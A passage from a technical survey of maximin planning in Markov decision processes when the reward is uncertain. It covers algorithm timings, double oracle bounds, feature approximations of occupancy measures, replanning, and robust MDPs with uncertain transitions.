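|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 31 s | 85 s | 114 s | 3,652 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 589 s | 1,470 s | 1,874 s | 29,989 s |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 9 s | 35 s | 61 s | 792 s |
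| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11 s | 1,402 s | 2,321 s | 1,128 s |

Here the direct program was 2.5 times faster than the best alternative on the largest grid, and about 100 times faster with 2,304 candidates.

The planning routine explains much of the disagreement. The sensor-avoiding robot moved deterministically, so each best response could be found with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which is far faster than a general solver. In the random gridworlds, each round needed value iteration, policy iteration or another linear program. The number of rounds probably mattered too, since double oracle recomputes the best mixture each round, while multiplicative weights changes its weights gradually.

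The versions with value and policy iteration did poorly with 2,304 candidates because they evaluated every policy separately under every candidate. Increasing the number of candidates from 64 to 2,304, a factor of 36, multiplied the time with policy iteration by 40. The version with linear programming computed the occupancy measure and calculated all the returns from it, and its time rose by only 43%. The other versions could have done the same by solving one linear system for $x$ in each round. The test problem also favored the direct program, because each candidate rewarded a single region of the grid and the regions didn't overlap, so extra candidates added almost no coefficients.

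The two studies also measured different things. Double oracle stopped when its bounds showed it was close to the optimum. Syed and colleagues recorded the time until a policy reached 95% of the expert's return under the true reward function, which is weak evidence of how long it takes to find the maximin value.

Both sets of timings are out of date. The direct program took 8,713 seconds in 2003 on the 135 × 113 grid, which has 244,080 state-action pairs, but 589 seconds in 2008 on the 256 × 256 grid, which has 262,144. Differences this large in hardware, memory, software and problem structure can easily outweigh the difference between algorithms, and both studies predate GPU solvers. The direct program is still hard to beat unless the planner has a fast, specialised way to solve each ordinary MDP.

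### Planning without a list of states

Classical planners search for a minimum-cost sequence of deterministic actions. They work from a compact description of the problem and generate states only as the search reaches them. Horčík and colleagues used them to compute the planning player's best responses in the double oracle algorithm. The adversary chose from a list of cost functions, each representing, for example, an ambush on a different road.

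With a 30-minute limit, the best planner solved the initial planning task in 146 instances, and double oracle then found the maximin solution in 125 of them. A planner that can solve the initial task can therefore often solve the maximin version too. The exception was a data-network problem, where double oracle finished only 3 of 12 instances. Across the five kinds of problem, double oracle took between 5 and 18 rounds on average, with a maximum of 60. The final strategies mixed between 2 and 9 plans on average.

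The planner took nearly all the running time, and later rounds tended to be slower. The original costs are often simple, but a weighted average of several cost functions gives many actions slightly different costs, which makes the search harder. In a ranger-patrol instance that took 54 rounds, the time per plan rose steadily as the algorithm approached the solution. Multiplying the time of the first round by the expected number of rounds will therefore underestimate the total time.

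### Can double oracle take exponentially long?

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to list, but they construct games where it needs exponentially many. In one, both players secretly choose a number with $k$ binary digits. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly 1. The best response is always one more than the highest number in use. Starting from random numbers, double oracle therefore raises the highest number by 1 each round and takes on the order of $2^k$ rounds, even though a game with only about $k$ states can represent the choices.

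This result does not carry over directly to a listed set of rewards, because it depends on both players having exponentially many options. With listed candidates, the number game becomes a maximin problem with one state, $2^k$ actions and $2^k$ candidates, so the number of rounds is only proportional to the size of the input. Even so, double oracle may have to work through a large share of a long list.

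For a short list of reward functions, the number of rounds has a limit that does not depend on the number of states. The listed policies are already optimal at the weights from every earlier round, because the planner's oracle added a best policy for each. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best return under $w$, both over all policies and over the listed ones, changes by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total change in the weights. So if the oracle improves on the listed policies by more than $\epsilon$ in some round, that round's weights must differ from those of each earlier round by a total of more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$. Only a limited number of weight vectors can be that far apart.

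With two candidates, this allows at most $1 + 4/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ such rounds, or 401 for an error of 1% of the largest possible return. At most $K-1$ other rounds can occur that only add a candidate. However, the number of well-separated weight vectors grows exponentially with $K$, so the resulting bound is of little use for 50 candidates. McMahan likewise notes that the single oracle algorithm could take exponentially many rounds to finish with an exact solution. The planner can stop at any time and use the two bounds. If the bounds stop improving, it can use the direct program or multiplicative weights instead.

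### Approximating the occupancy measure with features

When the state space is too large for one variable per state-action pair, the planner can restrict $x$ to combinations of a few chosen feature vectors, $x = \sum_i \theta_i \phi_i$, and optimise the coefficients $\theta_i$. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) does this for learning from an expert. Since few combinations satisfy the flow constraints exactly, it subtracts a penalty for violating them, and it estimates the direction of each step from random samples of states and actions. The number of steps and samples depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

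The penalty has to outweigh any gain from violating the flow constraints. In the two-state example, the vector with $x(s_0,a)=2$, $x(s_0,b)=0$ and $x(s_1)=1$ appears to earn 2 under $r_1$ and 3 under $r_2$. It violates one flow constraint by 0.5, because it counts visits to $s_1$ that the agent never makes. The policy recovered from it is "always $a$", which guarantees 0. By the argument that produced the dual program, a violation can raise the apparent guarantee by at most the total violation times the largest $|v(s)|$ in a dual solution, here 2.4. A penalty of more than 2.4 per unit of violation is therefore enough in this example. For rewards between −1 and 1, any penalty above $1/(1-\gamma)$ is enough.

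The paper's error bound holds with high probability and compares the result with the best policy that the features can represent. If no good policy's occupancy measure is close to a combination of the features, the bound is still true but of little use. The bound also requires every feature to be positive for every state-action pair, and the samples to come from distributions that keep two of its constants small. Finding such features and distributions requires knowing the problem well.

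A safer choice is to use the occupancy measures of a few existing policies as features, with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. Every combination is then a valid occupancy measure, so the planner needs neither flow constraints nor a penalty. This gives the small program from step 1 of double oracle, whose only inputs are each policy's returns under each candidate. A simulator can estimate these returns, since each run of a policy gives a sample of its return under every candidate.

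Suppose there are 10 policies, 20 candidate reward functions and rewards between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 45,000 runs of each policy are enough to estimate all 200 returns to within $0.02/(1-\gamma)$ with 95% confidence. The guarantee of the chosen mixture is then off by at most the same amount. The planner also doesn't need to compute any occupancy measure, because the agent can draw one of the policies at the start of each run. However, this method doesn't show how much better a policy outside the ten might be.

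An upper bound would settle this, but it requires either an optimal policy for some mixture reward or a $v$ that satisfies the dual constraints for every state-action pair. Neither is available when the states can't be listed or described compactly enough for an exact planner. Zhang and Sandholm mention variants of double oracle that replace exact best responses with deep reinforcement learning, which researchers have applied to Stratego and StarCraft. A learned policy may earn less than the best return under a mixture reward, so its return does not give a valid upper bound on the maximin value. A known limit on this shortfall would restore the bound, but such limits are rarely available for neural networks. Planners can still use simulation to estimate what the policy earns under each candidate reward, but they can't show that the policy is close to maximin without an upper bound.

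### Choosing a method

The sizes below are rough, and a trial on a smaller version of the problem is a better guide than any table.

| Problem | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred thousand state-action pairs, $K$ up to thousands if each candidate rewards few pairs | Direct program with simplex or interior-point | High |
| Millions of pairs with sparse transitions | Direct program with a first-order solver, on a GPU if possible | Moderate |
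| A fast exact planner exists, $K$ up to about a hundred | Single or double oracle | High, if the bounds meet |
| A fast exact planner exists, and $K$ is too large to store | Double oracle with a search for the worst candidate | High, but possibly after many rounds |
| Only an approximate planner exists, and $K$ is large | Multiplicative weights, then a small program over the policies it finds | Low to moderate |
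| The states cannot be listed, but a simulator exists | Small program over a few existing policies | An estimated guarantee with no upper bound |

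## Checking the assumptions about information, time and transitions

The maximin program describes an agent that never sees its rewards, starts from a known distribution, follows one policy to the end and knows the transition probabilities. Real agents often differ. Some differences only mean that the agent could have earned more, while others make the computed guarantee false.

### Agents that see their rewards

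An agent that sees its rewards can learn which candidate is right. In the two-state example, taking $a$ once is enough, because a reward of 1 means $r_1$ and a reward of 0 means $r_2$. The agent can then stay for good or move at once. The test costs one step of delay if $r_2$ is right, which lowers the return under $r_2$ from 3 to 1.5. If the agent skips the test and moves immediately with probability $q$, its returns are

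$$V_1 = 2(1-q), \qquad V_2 = 3q + 1.5(1-q).$$

The two values are equal at $q = 1/7$, where each is $12/7$, or about 1.71, compared with 1.2 for an agent that sees nothing. No policy guarantees more, because if $r_1$ is drawn with probability $3/7$, moving at once and testing first are both worth $12/7$ on average, and no other option is better.

The gain can be larger when the agent is far-sighted. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where each action has reward 1 under its own candidate reward function and 0 under the other. Without observation, the best guaranteed return is $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that sees its first reward knows the right action from then on and can guarantee $0.5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the two guarantees are 50 and 99.5.

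To find out whether this applies, the planner should check everything the agent receives during a run, since scores, complaints and corrections can all reveal the reward. Overlooking such a signal doesn't lower the guarantee, because an agent that ignores its rewards still achieves the value computed by the linear program. Relying on a signal that doesn't work can lower it. If the agent follows the testing policy but the reward signal is broken and always reads 0, the agent moves at step 1 even if $r_1$ is right. Its guarantee then falls to $6/7$, below the 1.2 it could have had without any signal.

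When the rewards are visible and free of noise, a larger linear program finds the best policy. The agent keeps track of the group $C$ of candidates that agree with every reward so far. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ splits $C$ into smaller groups, one for each value of $r_k(s,a)$. Let $x(s,C,a)$ be the discounted visits when the right candidate is in $C$. This number is the same for every candidate in $C$, because they have all produced the same observations. The flow constraints become

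$$\sum_a x(s,C,a) = p_0(s)\,\mathbf{1}[C = \text{all}] + \gamma \sum_{(s',C',a') \to C} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',C',a'),$$

where the last sum covers the cases in which taking $a'$ in $s'$ splits off $C$ from $C'$, or leaves $C' = C$ whole. The return under candidate $k$ adds up $r_k(s,a)\,x(s,C,a)$ over all groups that contain $k$, and the rest of the maximin program stays the same. There can be up to $2^K-1$ groups, which is 1,023 for ten candidates and about a million for twenty, although many of them may be unreachable. With noisy rewards the groups no longer split cleanly, and the problem becomes much harder.

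### When the truth may be a blend

A list of rewards and its convex hull have the same maximin policies if the agent does not see the rewards, but can have different ones if it does. Grand-Clément shows that seeing the rewards does not raise the guarantee when the set is convex and compact, because the minimax equality still holds.

The two-state example shows why. Suppose the true reward function may be any average $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$. Taking $a$ once pays $w$, so the agent learns the reward function exactly. But at $w = 0.6$ every policy earns 1.2, and knowing $w$ is no help. Even an agent that knew the reward function before acting could guarantee only 1.2:

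| What the agent knows | Guarantee over $r_1$ and $r_2$ | Guarantee over all averages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reward | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Each reward as it arrives | 1.71 | 1.2 |
| The reward function before acting | 2 | 1.2 |

The planner therefore has to decide whether a blend of the candidate reward functions could be the true one. If the candidates represent sensor placements, an average of two is not a possible placement. If they are rough guesses at what a user wants, the user's actual preferences may well lie between them.

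Learning can be worthwhile even when it does not raise the guarantee. Suppose the agent takes $a$ at step 0 with probability $6/7$, stays if the reward it sees is above 0.6, and otherwise moves. This policy guarantees $12/7$ if the true reward function is $r_1$ or $r_2$. Over all weighted averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ it guarantees 1.2, and it earns more than that except at $w = 0.6$. The stationary maximin policy earns 1.2 for every $w$, so the learning policy is the better choice whether the set contains only $r_1$ and $r_2$ or all their averages.

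### When the reward function is known before the run

If the agent learns the reward function before it acts and has time to compute, it can solve an ordinary MDP. If it has no time, the planner can prepare several policies for the agent to choose from. When there are few candidate reward functions, the planner stores the best policy for each. If it can't store that many, it can divide the candidates into groups and solve one maximin program per group. The guarantee is the lowest of the groups' values. Finding the best division means trying many, because the number of possible divisions grows quickly with $K$.

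Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, study this problem for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. The weights $w$ can be any vector of length at most 1. Let $\psi_i$ be the vector of expected discounted feature totals of policy $i$, scaled by $1-\gamma$. When the weights are revealed, the agent follows the prepared policy with the highest return, so the planner wants a set of policies that makes

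$$\min_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\ \max_i\ w\cdot\psi_i$$

as high as possible. The algorithm starts with a policy that is optimal for random weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights under which the best prepared policy does worst. This is a small convex problem.
2. Find an optimal policy for those weights.
3. If it does better than the prepared policies there, add it to the set. Otherwise, stop.

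Zahavy and colleagues prove that the guarantee rises every time the algorithm adds a policy, and that when the algorithm stops, no single addition would help. They say that in general nothing is known about the value the guarantee reaches, but this value follows from the minimax equality. When the algorithm stops, no policy earns more under the final weights than the prepared ones do, so the guarantee equals the maximin value of the whole problem. A single maximin policy, chosen without seeing the weights, has the same guarantee.

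When the set of rewards is convex, preparing several policies therefore helps only outside the worst case. Experiments in a 10 × 10 gridworld with several kinds of item compared the algorithm with two simpler ways of building a set of policies, using one policy per feature or policies for random weights. The algorithm had the best worst-case return. It also needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1 over 500 random weight vectors, while the simpler methods needed seven and nine. Any single policy would average about zero on this test, because each weight vector is as likely as its negative, so the whole 0.1 comes from choosing a policy after the weights are known.

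The agent can also combine the prepared policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. This method, called generalised policy improvement, never does worse than picking one policy for the whole run, and it did better in the gridworld. In further tests with six simulated bodies, such as a cheetah and a walker, the worst case improved as the set of policies grew, and the policies produced clearly different movements and postures.

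How varied the policies are depends on the shape of the reward set. Zahavy and colleagues point out that if each weight can separately lie between −1 and 1 and the features are never negative, the worst weights are −1 for every feature, whatever policies are in the set. The algorithm then does not need to collect different policies.

### Dependence on the starting state

With several candidates, the best policy can depend on the starting distribution. In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in $s_1$ with some probability. Those runs earn 6 under $r_2$ and nothing under $r_1$, so the policy in $s_0$ shifts towards $r_1$:

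| Probability of starting in $s_1$ | Probability of $a$ in $s_0$ | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |

The policy does not depend on the starting distribution if rewards in different states vary independently, because the adversary can then choose each state's reward separately. In most candidate lists, the rewards do not vary independently. The planner can test for dependence on the starting distribution by solving the program with a few different ones and comparing the policies.

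A policy with a good guarantee averaged over a random start can still do badly from particular starts. When the chance of starting in $s_1$ is 0.25, the agent always stays if it begins in $s_0$, and all those runs get zero reward under $r_2$. That is acceptable if only the average over runs matters. If runs from different starts affect different people, the planner should solve a separate program for each starting state and let the agent remember where it began. The combined policy is optimal from each fixed start. Grand-Clément uses the same construction for uncertain transitions.

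### Replanning during the run

Many controllers replan after every step. In an ordinary MDP this makes no difference, because the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal, but a maximin agent that replans may abandon its original plan even though it has learned nothing about the rewards.

In the two-state example, the original plan takes $a$ with probability 0.75 at every step. Suppose the agent has stayed for one step. It cannot see its reward, but it can work out that it has earned 1 if $r_1$ is right and 0 if $r_2$ is right. Let $x$ be the discounted number of times it will take $a$ from now on, counted from the current step. Its total returns are then

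$$V_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 x, \qquad V_2 = \tfrac12(3 - 1.5x).$$

They are equal at $x = 0.4$, which corresponds to taking $a$ with probability $1/3$. After staying for a second step, the agent has earned 1.5 under $r_1$ and can get at most 0.75 under $r_2$, so it moves at once.

Each revision looks sensible when the agent makes it. After one step of staying, it raises the worst case of the current run from 0.6 to 1.2. But the original plan also counted the runs that moved immediately and earn 3 under $r_2$. An agent that has stayed leaves those runs out and compensates for a shortage under $r_2$ that they had already covered. Seen from the start, the revisions lower the guarantee:

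| Behaviour | Probability of $a$ at steps 0, 1, 2 | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original plan | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Replan after every step | 0.75, 0.33, 0 | 0.875 | 1.69 | 0.875 |
| Plan with a clock | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last row shows that choosing the plan carefully can sometimes remove the conflict. Its policy always stays at step 0, takes $a$ with probability 0.4 at step 1, and moves at step 2 if it is still in $s_0$. It has the same occupancy measure as the original plan, so it is also a maximin policy. If the agent recalculates at any point, the rest of the plan is still optimal.

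Such a plan does not always exist. With a 0.25 chance of starting in $s_1$, the only optimal plan is to stay in $s_0$ forever. If the agent instead solves the problem again once it is in $s_0$, it takes $a$ with probability 0.75, and the guarantee over both starts falls from 1.5 to 0.9.

This case shows that leaving out past rewards does not always solve the problem. The safe course is to compute the policy once, store it and follow it. If new information makes replanning necessary, the planner should solve the program from the original starting distribution and hold fixed the decisions already made, so that the objective still includes runs that went differently. Before deploying a controller that replans anyway, the planner can write out what the controller would do after each history and evaluate that behaviour under every candidate reward function.

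### Uncertain transitions

The return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the transition probabilities. Suppose action $a$ in the two-state example keeps the agent in $s_0$ with probability $p$ and otherwise moves it to $s_1$. Always taking $a$ then earns $1/(1-p/2)$ under $r_1$. This is 1 at $p = 0$ and 2 at $p = 1$, but about 1.33 at $p = 1/2$, where a linear function would give 1.5. The return is nonlinear because the chance of still being in $s_0$ after several steps is a power of $p$, just as it was a power of the agent's action probability.

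A policy has a different occupancy measure under each transition model, and requiring all these measures to come from one policy is a nonlinear constraint. For a convex set of transition models, checking the corners is not enough, because the worst model can lie inside the set. Grand-Clément also gives a two-state problem with rational data and $\gamma = 1/2$ in which the best policy takes an action with probability $\sqrt3 - 1$. A linear program with rational data has a rational solution if it has any, so no such program can produce this policy exactly.

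Stationary policies may also no longer be enough, because the agent can learn from the states it sees. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state that pays 1 and the other to a bad state that pays nothing, but the agent does not know in advance which action leads to which state. After each outcome, it returns to choose again. The best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 every time and earns about 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that remembers the first outcome can randomize once, choose the good action from then on, and earn about 4.29.

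Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy for just two transition models is NP-hard. Evaluating a given policy is easy for a finite list of models, since it takes one linear system per model, but even that is NP-hard for a general convex set. The proof uses a network of states with no actions to choose and a reward of 1 in the starting state. The adversary picks transition probabilities along the network's links to make the agent return to the start as rarely as possible, and the probabilities into each state must also add up to 1. With $n$ states, the total discounted reward is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can reach this bound only if some route visits every state once and comes back. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem.

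### Rectangular sets

The usual way to make the problem manageable is to assume that the adversary chooses the transitions in each state independently. The set of possible transitions is then called rectangular because, like a rectangle, it is a product of separate ranges. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, one of the two main versions, the transition probabilities of every state-action pair vary independently. In an $s$-rectangular set, the other version, different states are independent, but the actions within one state can share a limit.

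With one reward function and an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, robust value iteration repeats the update

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a\ \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the possible distributions over next states. Some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. For $s$-rectangular sets that are convex, a stationary policy is still optimal, but it may have to randomise. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, solve the case in which the deviations from the estimated probabilities have a fixed budget in each state. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than algorithms for an ordinary MDP.

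Independence is often a poor description of the uncertainty. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two common exceptions. A confidence region estimated from data limits the errors jointly, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. In medicine, a patient's genetic background may affect many transitions at once. A rectangular set that covers all these possibilities gives a valid guarantee, but the guarantee may be too low because the set also includes combinations that cannot occur. If the transitions can change after each visit, in response to the current state, the rectangular set is the right one. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary who can change the transitions in this way is exactly as strong as one who makes a single fixed choice from the rectangular set.

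Wang and Si propose learning as an alternative for agents that maximise long-run average reward and face one fixed but unknown transition model. They prove that a learning algorithm is optimal in the worst case if its total shortfall grows more slowly than time under every model in the set. Because exploration can still reduce reward in the early stages, their own policy begins with the best behaviour for the worst model and runs a statistical test on the observed transitions. If the test rejects the model, the policy switches to learning for the rest of that stage. This keeps the expected shortfall against the worst-case average bounded, however long the run. The result assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is not true in the two-state example because $s_1$ is absorbing.

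### Rewards and transitions uncertain together

Rectangular methods do not combine easily with a list of candidate rewards, because they require all uncertainty, including uncertainty about the rewards, to be independent across states. In the two-state example, this requirement reduces every guarantee to zero.

When a reward depends on the next state and the transitions are known, the planner can replace the reward with its average over next states. If the transitions are unknown, that average multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown rewards. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is a polytope and independent across states. The proof appears in preprint notes that credit ChatGPT with finding it, and it is short enough to check by hand.

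The proof needs only one uncertain state and one action. The action moves the agent to a vertex of a network, and the adversary chooses the probabilities $z$ of reaching each vertex. Let $M$ be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of vertices and 0 elsewhere. The reward for arriving at vertex $j$ is the $j$-th entry of $-Mz$, so the expected reward is $-z^\top M z$. By a known theorem, its lowest value is $-1 + 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest set of vertices that are all linked to each other. Finding that size is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is too. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this source of hardness is absent, and convex sets that are independent across states are again tractable.

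A planner who is uncertain about both the reward function and the transitions can still compute a guarantee for a given policy. Suppose the transitions come from a rectangular set, and the true reward function is one of the candidates, fixed but unknown. For each candidate, the planner applies the update above, but averages over actions using the policy's probabilities instead of taking the maximum. This gives the policy's exact worst case over transitions for that candidate, and the lowest of these values is guaranteed under both kinds of uncertainty. In the two-state example, suppose each action in $s_0$ has the wrong effect with a probability of up to 0.05. The maximin policy's worst case is then 1.165 under $r_1$ and 1.152 under $r_2$, so its guarantee falls from 1.2 to 1.152.

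### When the transitions are slightly wrong

A simple bound shows how much small errors can cost without any further optimisation. Let $\delta$ be the largest total error in any row of the transition table, so that moving 5% of the probability from one next state to another gives $\delta = 0.1$. For a fixed policy and candidate, let $v$ be the values under the assumed probabilities $P$ and $\tilde v$ the values under the true probabilities $\tilde P$. Subtracting their equations gives

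$$\tilde v(s) - v(s) = \gamma\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'}\Big[(\tilde P - P)(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\big(\tilde v(s') - v(s')\big)\Big].$$

The errors in a row add up to zero, so the first part of the sum is at most $\delta/2$ times the difference between the highest and lowest entries of $v$. The second part is at most the largest gap between $\tilde v$ and $v$. Solving for that gap gives

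$$|\tilde V_k - V_k| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,(\max v_k - \min v_k)}{2(1-\gamma)} \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where the last step assumes rewards between −1 and 1. If $B$ is the number on the right, the computed policy earns at least $t^* - B$ in the true environment, and no other policy guarantees more than $2B$ above what it does. The planner should take $v_k$ from the evaluation of the complete policy, including its fallback actions, because wrong transitions can lead to states that the model says the agent never visits.

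The bound on the right grows quickly with the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of $\delta = 0.01$ can change a return by at most 0.9, when the largest possible return is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error gives a bound of 99 out of 100, which barely limits the change. Keeping the bound to 1% of the largest return at this discount factor would require rows accurate to about 0.0001. The middle expression is often much smaller, because the values of different states may be close together. In the two-state example with $\delta = 0.1$, it is 0.06 under $r_1$ and 0.24 under $r_2$, while the actual worst-case losses were 0.035 and 0.048.

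The occupancy measure also provides an easy test after deployment. The planner can record how often the agent takes each action in each state, discount the counts, average them over many runs and compare them with $x$. Differences too large to be chance mean that the transition table, the starting distribution or the implementation of the policy is wrong. A good match is weaker evidence, because it doesn't test transitions from state-action pairs the agent never visits.
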